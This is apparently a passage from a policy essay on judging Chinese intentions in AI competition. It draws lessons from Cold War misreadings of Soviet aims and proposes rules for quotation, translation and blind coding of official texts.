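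In the late 1980s the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted unequal cuts in missiles, began to withdraw from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections. President Ronald Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, concluded that Soviet intentions had changed. Reagan also repeatedly cited his liking for Gorbachev, whom he had met at four summits. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary until 1987, saw the same concessions but still believed in 1990 that they did not show the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive aims. American intelligence agencies did not revise their estimates of Soviet objectives until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan changed his view.

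Chamberlain relied on personal impressions too, with disastrous results. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, he wrote that he had seen "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Other cabinet members thought Hitler's broken promises were better evidence.

Yarhi-Milo found strong support for selective attention in all three cases. Costly behaviour changed some leaders' minds, but they rarely agreed on which acts counted. She did not try to judge who was right about the adversary. All her observers were British or American, so the study does not show how Chinese leaders read the United States. A later article, *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun 2020), also found that people accept signals that fit their beliefs and dismiss those that don't.

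These findings imply limits to what better translation can achieve. If Trump judges adversaries as Reagan and Chamberlain did, his personal impressions of Xi may matter more to American policy than any translation of *anquan*. The findings also show that a signal can fail even when it requires a real sacrifice. Beijing could hold back its best model for safety tests, and an American official as distrustful as Weinberger could still see it as a trick.

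### Whether only capabilities matter

Some strategists would call this inquiry a distraction. They argue that intentions are hard to know and can change suddenly, so the United States should prepare for what China is able to do. Patell and Guest's point about changing leaders supports this argument. For some decisions, the strategists are right. American hospitals, for example, should protect their networks against attacks that use Chinese models, whatever Xi thinks about loss of control.

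Estimates of an adversary's capabilities have misled governments about what it would do. In April 1938 Britain's military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and they generally inferred from such estimates that Germany was unlikely to risk war soon. War began in September 1939. In the 1980s American intelligence made the opposite mistake, overestimating Soviet forces and therefore Soviet hostility. Yarhi-Milo also found that analysts sometimes reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future forces and then using those estimates to predict intentions.

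*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) argues that other states struggle to tell why a government is developing AI, because one general model can serve both civilian and military purposes. A new missile has few peaceful uses, but a better Chinese language model could be for hospitals, the army or both.

The objection that intentions don't matter also weakens much of the case made by advocates of an AI race. If it is right, they have no need to quote the 2017 plan or PLA Daily and should argue only from chips, models and military purchases.

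### Testing an offer that may be insincere

Advocates of cooperation have their own reason to think sincerity matters less than it seems, which is that an American government can test a Chinese offer without believing it. Graylin calls the sceptics "right about motive but wrong about consequence". He would judge an arrangement by whether it improves on the present situation and gives each side new ways to check on the other. As a precedent, he cites the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which the United States and the Soviet Union concluded while both expected to remain adversaries.

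Reagan's dealings with Gorbachev show how such a test can work. He privately gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and by late 1987 some of them were receiving exit permits. The request was specific, American officials could see whether it was met, and the United States would have lost nothing if Gorbachev had refused.

A badly chosen test of a country's intentions can reveal them too late. In 1937 Britain's ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, wrote that he would doubt Germany's aggressive intentions towards Britain until it went back on the 1935 Anglo-German Naval Agreement. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, six weeks after German troops had occupied Prague.

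Graylin's proposals differ in how much Washington would lose if China turned out to be insincere. It would lose little by agreeing to a shared vocabulary for AI incidents or a set of safety tests that both governments recognise. He also suggests removing a few non-sensitive Chinese companies from American restriction lists as a trial, and describes this as reversible. Washington could put a company back, but it could not recover what the company had bought or learned in the meantime. It would therefore need better evidence of Chinese intentions for this proposal than for the other two.

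### The cost of each mistake

If the United States trusted a false Chinese promise, it might relax chip controls or slow its own companies while China continued in secret. It might also legitimise censorship by endorsing it as "AI safety". If the United States wrongly concluded that China was racing, it could miss a chance to reduce a danger to both countries, and its own crash programme might start a race. Patell and Guest warn that governments afraid of American AI might develop their own more recklessly to keep up. At the extreme, they might attack to prevent the United States from gaining a decisive advantage, though specialists differ widely on how likely that is.

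How much evidence a government needs before accepting an offer depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. Let L be the loss from accepting an insincere offer, and B the loss from refusing a sincere one. Accepting is the better choice when the probability that the offer is sincere is greater than L ÷ (L + B). If accepting an insincere offer is four times as harmful as refusing a sincere one, the government should be more than 80% sure. If it is only a quarter as harmful, as might be true of a shared incident vocabulary, anything above 20% is enough.

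Under these assumptions, the reader who began at 30% should accept the vocabulary before seeing any new evidence, but should reject the riskier offer even after the regulator's act raises their belief to 68%. If the two losses were equal, the threshold would be 50%, so the act would change the reader's decision but the stock phrase would not.

Much of the disagreement about L and B is about AI rather than China. Someone who thinks uncontrolled AI could kill everyone will set B very high and want to test almost any offer, while someone who thinks the main danger is a Chinese military lead will set L high and refuse most offers. They could agree on how to translate every Chinese text and still disagree about what to do.

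## Standards of evidence that would bind both camps

Rules about quotation can make it harder to win an argument with one well-chosen line, if both sides accept them before they know which side the rules will embarrass. They can't settle how much risk a government should take. American specialists had a similar argument in the 1970s, when they drew opposite conclusions from Soviet military writing. After the Cold War, some of the people who had run Soviet nuclear policy answered questions about that policy.

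### Pipes, Garthoff and the Soviet generals

Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, argued in the late 1970s that Soviet leaders did not see nuclear war as mutual suicide and thought the better-prepared country "could win and emerge a viable society". In 1976 he had served on Team B, a panel of outsiders invited by the director of the CIA to challenge the agency's estimates, and the panel had reached much the same view. Raymond Garthoff, who had taken part in arms negotiations with Moscow, held that Soviet leaders thought a balance based on mutual deterrence was basically stable and the best protection against war.

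John Hines, a former American defence analyst, interviewed about twenty Soviet officers, officials and scientists from 1990 onwards. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995) compares their answers with what Americans had believed. The interviews count against Pipes on the main point. In June 1968 a council of the Soviet defence ministry heard modelling results showing that the country could not win a nuclear war, whether it struck first or second. One analyst told Hines that the state kept up the official belief in victory for ideological reasons. An American could therefore quote Soviet texts accurately and still misjudge what the leaders believed. But a faction did support the position in the texts. Andrei Grechko, the defence minister until 1976, resisted spending on missiles that could survive an attack and seems to have preferred to strike first.

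Garthoff was right that Soviet leaders accepted deterrence. He also believed, from published material and conversations with Soviet diplomats, that they accepted their own vulnerability. But the officials told Hines that they had considered the nuclear balance unstable, had wanted superiority and had never regarded their vulnerability as desirable. Hines found that American assessments erred more often by exaggerating Soviet aggressiveness, so he did not consider the two sides equally wrong.

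Almost all the Americans overlooked the power of the Soviet arms industry. Pipes told WGBH, Boston's public broadcaster, that Team B had puzzled over why Moscow kept developing new missiles after it drew level with the United States in 1969. Team B concluded that Moscow had a strategy for fighting a nuclear war. Hines heard another explanation, in which a factory director asked the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, to take a few dozen more missiles. Ustinov asked what he would do with them, but took them after the director replied, "how will we feed the workers?"

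The interviews are only a partial check. The elderly interviewees were defending their careers, so they had reason to blame the factories and deny any wish for war. They also contradicted each other on whether an automatic launch system had ever gone into service. Hines could not access the relevant archives for the years after 1963. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) published a version of the study written for the Pentagon and agreed that the evidence does not support Pipes. It also reported that Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the work, was not entirely persuaded about the industrialists.

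Hines's account of how the mistakes arose is more useful here than his verdict on who was right. Some analysts picked statements from across thirty years and presented them as current doctrine. Some assumed that the Soviet leadership had a single view and dismissed contrary statements as propaganda. Americans compared what Soviet generals wrote about fighting wars with what American political scientists wrote about avoiding them. Translators also added their own slant. Some Americans translated *voina*, the ordinary Russian word for "war", as "war-fighting". Soviet translators rendered American "deterrence" as *ustrashenie*, which suggests terrorising someone, but called Soviet deterrence *sderzhivanie*, "restraint".

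Fritz Ermarth, another American strategist of the period, saw the need for a shared method. In *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought*, an article in the CIA's files, he called for an "intellectual discipline of comparative military doctrine".

### Seven rules

Each of the following rules would have corrected or weakened a claim on both sides of the argument about China:

| Rule | Race reading | Cooperation reading |
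|---|---|---|
| Print the original beside the English | Schmidt's "dominate", for a goal of becoming a main centre of innovation | Quotations from the official English of Xi's 2026 speech, which lost the equal weight he gave to development |
| Name the issuer and its rank | Alibaba's chief executive as a guide to the party-state's view | A professor's fear of extinction as a Chinese "desire to coordinate" |
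| Quote the nearest passage that cuts the other way | The 2017 plan's "strategic initiative", without the rivals it was answering | Xi on human control, without his complaint about national security |
| Gloss disputed terms | "AGI" in CSET's summary of the 2017 plan | "AI safety" for *anquan* in the companies' 2024 pledge |
| Fix the set of documents before searching it | The Jamestown Foundation's case on AGI, which would have had to count the "AI+" plan's silence | MIRI's list of promising signals |
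| State in advance what would change your mind | Reading both open models and a ban on exporting them as hostile | Reading a ban on exporting models as proof that Beijing fears misuse |
| Check words against conduct | Helberg's statement that China is "racing towards AGI" | International safety commitments that Chinese companies signed and did not fulfil |

Printing the original Chinese takes a line or a footnote, though a writer who has been working from English must first find it. Anyone who reads Chinese can then check the translation in seconds, which was impossible with The Economist's account of what Xi meant by "controllable".

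Naming the issuer makes a claim less striking, since "a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences fears extinction" has less force than "China fears extinction". It also requires knowledge that many writers lack, because the standing of a committee or a newspaper column is rarely obvious to outsiders.

The contrary passage has to be the nearest one because a writer who can choose any of them may choose the weakest. Pairing passages this way adds length and can create false balance. Risk is a minor theme of the 2017 plan, and a writer who paired every line on industry with a line on risk would make risk look like half the document. The writer can avoid this by stating roughly how much of the text each theme occupies.

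A gloss is a short note on what else a word could mean. DigiChina's 2025 forum on a Politburo study session about AI included a good example. Two contributors quoted Xi's call for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI, and the editor noted that the project had translated the same phrase in 2018 as "secure, reliable, and controllable". Someone who compared only the English versions might have reported that Xi had moved from security to safety, although the Chinese phrase was the same. Glosses slow readers down, so they are worth including only for the few words on which an argument depends.

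A writer who chooses the documents before searching them avoids the fault Hines found in analysts who picked what suited them from three decades of texts. The writer lists the texts, explains why they belong together, and then reports what each one contains, even if it has nothing useful. The list will sometimes leave out an important text. A list made in October 2026, for example, would have missed the warning about human survival that the Party's theory journal published in November. The writer can add a late text but should label it as an addition.

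People rarely want to say in advance what would prove them wrong, because opponents will remember it. An advocate of cooperation might write that Beijing's safety frameworks should count only as advice if it has issued no binding rule on loss of control by the end of 2028. An advocate of a race might specify how much computing power the Chinese state would have to gather in one place to count as "racing". Kyle Chan's three signs of a sprint come close to such a test. The test also has to be a good one, and Britain's ambassador used a poor one when he judged Hitler by a naval agreement.

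Conduct can mislead too. Team B checked words against conduct, but it drew the wrong conclusion from the missiles because its members did not consider that factories might be building them to keep workers employed. A writer who cites Chinese spending, chip purchases or model releases should therefore give at least one other explanation for them and say why it is less likely.

### Blind coding

These rules still leave the writer to judge what a passage means. Researchers in the social sciences reduce that freedom by giving the job to people who do not know what answer the writer hopes for. For a dispute over Chinese texts, the procedure could work as follows:

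1. The researchers publish the list of documents and divide each one into passages, such as paragraphs.
2. They write a codebook that defines each label, with examples and borderline cases. One label might be "concern that people could lose control of AI", and another "military use of AI".
3. They try the codebook on documents outside the list and rewrite any definition that causes confusion.
4. They shuffle the passages and remove titles, dates and names where possible.
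5. Two people who read both Chinese and English, and who have not heard the hypothesis, label every passage in Chinese without consulting each other.
6. The researchers calculate how well the two agree, and only then settle the disagreements, usually with a third reader.
7. They publish the labels, the disagreements and the level of agreement.

The raw rate of agreement can overstate the coders' reliability, because two people labelling at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreements and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance, kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ). It is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

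Suppose two coders label 100 passages "yes" or "no" and agree on 80. Each says yes to half the passages. By chance, they would both say yes to 25 passages (0.5 × 0.5) and both say no to another 25, which makes 50 agreements. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. The coders achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance, which many researchers would call moderate.

The correction matters most when a theme is rare, as warnings about loss of control are in most Chinese plans. Suppose each coder says yes to only 10 passages in 100, and never to the same one. They still agree on 80 passages, because they both say no to those. But chance alone would produce 82 agreements (81 for "no" and 1 for "yes"), so kappa is slightly negative:

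| | Both say yes | Both say no | Disagree | Agreements expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common theme | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 0.6 |
| Rare theme | 0 | 80 | 20 | 82 | −0.11 |

In the second case, a report could truthfully say that two experts agreed 80% of the time, even though they never agreed on an example of what they were looking for.

A low kappa can itself be a finding, because if two competent readers cannot agree on whether *tongyong rengong zhineng* means human-level AI in a set of official documents, nobody should translate it as "AGI" without a note. A high kappa does not prove that the coders are right, since two people with the same training may make the same mistake. Hiding the issuer also makes stock phrases harder to recognise, because a reader often needs to know who is speaking. The method measures what texts contain, so it would not have revealed that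 Soviet leaders privately doubted their own doctrine of victory.

### What researchers and translators already do

The most systematic comparison so far is *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Jeffrey Ding and Kristy Loke. In April 2024 the team gathered 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, mainly from a policy database and a report on AI safety in China, and read them in the original languages. They limited government texts to the national level and concentrated on 2023 onwards, with some stated exceptions. They also excluded international declarations, because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. Much of the official evidence in MIRI's memo comes from diplomacy, so they would probably have excluded it too.

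The researchers sorted 430 quotations by type of risk and method of governance, then graded how much the two countries overlapped. They found strong overlap on reliability and on making AI systems transparent to users, moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities such as help with building weapons, and weak overlap on privacy. Two authors graded each topic independently and discussed their differences until they agreed. They did not calculate kappa or a similar measure of agreement, and they knew that the aim was to find common ground.

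Because of that aim, Siddiqui and colleagues discuss only the topics with strong or moderate overlap and list the weak ones in a summary table. One of the weak topics is "input controls", which includes limits on the sale of computing power and is the closest to the dispute over chips. A team looking for obstacles could have written a very different paper from the same 430 quotations. The rank of the sources also matters. Overlap was "strong" on bringing companies, experts and officials together, but the explicit Chinese calls for this came from draft laws by scholars. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from an order by President Joe Biden that Trump later rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on that order.

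Using software to search for patterns can keep a researcher's hopes from influencing the search. Hine and Floridi (2022), in *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, used programs to identify each document's most distinctive words, score its emotional tone and find copied passages. The full report of an American commission on AI and national security mentioned China 205 times. Only one of the national Chinese documents mentioned America. It did so eight times, mostly alongside the European Union or Japan or in connection with technical standards.

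Word counts miss allusions to the United States, such as Xi's remark that a "certain country" should not perform solo. They therefore can't prove that China is not preoccupied with the United States, though an advocate of cooperation might read them that way. Counting *anquan* also doesn't show whether the word means safety or security.

Searching for copied text is more promising because it can detect stock phrases automatically. Hine and Floridi compared local Chinese AI plans with a national action plan of 2017 and found 418 substantial matches, after discarding 126 instances of "by 2020". Shenzhen and a district of Guangzhou had both copied a passage on medical research wholesale. Hine and Floridi wondered whether some local governments were copying merely as a formality to show loyalty. An analyst who removed such passages before counting would avoid mistaking one sentence, repeated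 by a dozen cities, for a dozen separate commitments. The threshold for a match needs care, because the program accepted matches as short as four characters, the length of the Chinese for "artificial intelligence".

The researchers chose documents less systematically than they analyzed them. They found provincial plans by searching Google for each province's name and a set phrase, and came across most of the lower-level plans incidentally. But they published their code, so a critic can run it on a different set of documents.

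CSIS Interpret, a translation project at a Washington think tank, gives two specialists the same translated texts. For *Chinese Assessments of AI* (Arcesati and Creemers), the texts were an academic article, a white paper from a state think tank, remarks by a vice minister and the summary of a cabinet meeting. Both found that officials wanted growth from AI and worried about controlling information. But Arcesati expected China to concentrate on developing countries and their technical standards, while Creemers stressed that China's industrial plans would make its economy a stronger competitor to the West.

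Both specialists took most of their material on rivalry with America from the academic article, written by a journalism professor and a master's student. A different article could have changed both commentaries, and comparing them would not have revealed the article's influence. The project could reduce this risk by letting each specialist add one document that the other must discuss.

DigiChina's forums invite more people but constrain them less. In the 2025 forum, eight specialists responded to the same official account of Xi's remarks to the Politburo. Paul Triolo focused on the passage about chips and software and concluded "game on for AI supremacy". Scott Singer focused on "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since earlier statements. Gabriel Wagner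 and Jason Zhou, of the consultancy Concordia AI, compared the wording with a 2018 study session and other official texts. They found that "unprecedented" was new as a description of the risks, but that Xi was amplifying existing policy rather than redirecting it.

Triolo and Singer could both be right, since Xi said both things. Wagner and Zhou's answer is the most useful for judging change, because they named the earlier documents they were comparing against. A forum could ask every contributor to do the same. But its choice of whom to invite can also be selective, and readers do not learn who declined or was never asked.

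Translation projects choose which documents to translate. In an interview for *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* (Hendrix 2025), Graham Webster said that DigiChina had begun by translating raw policy documents but that this work had become "a little less important" in recent years. Machines now do much of this translation. ChinaTalk used Anthropic's Claude to set Chinese passages beside English ones in its comparison of the Chinese and American AI plans of 2025.

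A remark by Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped draft the Chinese plan, shows the benefit of having both languages. ChinaTalk quotes him as saying that the drafters had agreed on the principle 不发展才是最大的不安全, which it translates as "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk". The last three characters, *bu anquan*, mean "not *anquan*", and *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so Zhou could equally have meant that failing to develop would be the greatest insecurity. A reader who sees the characters can spot the same word that appears in "AI safety". However, someone still chooses which passages to set side by side, and a machine translation doesn't show where the original is ambiguous. Asking the software for every defensible translation of a disputed word, with reasons, is an easy improvement.

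### Objections to the rules

Advocates who declare their purpose may fairly make only half of the case, but that does not excuse a quotation that would mislead someone about the sentence it came from. They may reply that they are openly partial, as MIRI is, and that nobody expects a newspaper columnist to argue the other side. Lawyers in court can be one-sided because the judge hears both sides and the opposing lawyer can read out the rest of the document. Most people who read a column or a briefing never see the other side's version.

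Advocates also have selfish reasons to accept limits, since others can misrepresent their views too. When a March 1979 article in The New York Review of Books said that Pipes had suggested the Soviet Union might well be planning a war, Pipes wrote in to deny it. The first view he listed in reply was that "The Soviet leadership does not desire war". People accused Pipes himself of misrepresenting the Russians in the same way. Hines had a worse experience in the early 1980s. To counter colleagues who thought that Soviet commanders would use nuclear weapons almost casually, he stressed how ready those commanders were to fight with conventional ones. He then found people citing his work as evidence that Moscow was preparing to start a conventional war, which he did not believe.

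A more serious objection is that secret evidence may matter more than anything a government publishes. A Hoover Institution commentary that recommends Pipes's work points out that most Soviet military literature was classified and that Moscow worked hard to persuade Americans that it shared their ideas about nuclear strategy. China could be doing the same with AI safety. Secret texts have sometimes been very informative. An Afghan colonel who studied at the Soviet General Staff academy from 1973 to 1975 copied out its lectures, and his copy later reached the American government. The lectures show little confidence in winning a nuclear war and largely match what the generals told Hines.

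But access to secrets did not prevent the mistakes of the 1970s and 1980s. Hines, who had worked with such material, thought that even the most sensitive evidence was often deeply ambiguous, and that analysts on both sides attacked anyone who said so. He found that several senior officials had judged Soviet aims better than the experts, partly because they examined the data themselves. An official who relies on secret evidence about Chinese AI can't print it beside an English translation, but can say that the conclusion depends on it, and should not present a public quotation as the reason instead. Inside the government, the other rules apply to stolen documents as well as published ones, since both have an author, a rank and surrounding text.

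The last objection is that few Western readers know Chinese, so most couldn't use the original text, and seeing it might even make them trust a bad translation more. But a few readers who can check the translation and publish corrections are enough to change how writers behave. Most people can't check the statistics in a medical trial either, yet they still benefit when researchers release the data. Four of the seven rules also require no Chinese from the reader: those on the issuer's rank, the list of documents, the advance test and the comparison with conduct.

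Following all seven rules would be too much for a 700-word column. A journalist could reasonably just name the speaker and check the sentences on either side of the quotation. A think tank's long report on Chinese intentions has room for all seven. Blind coding takes weeks of skilled work, so it makes sense mainly when a body such as the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission wants to recommend a national programme based on what China is supposed to have said.
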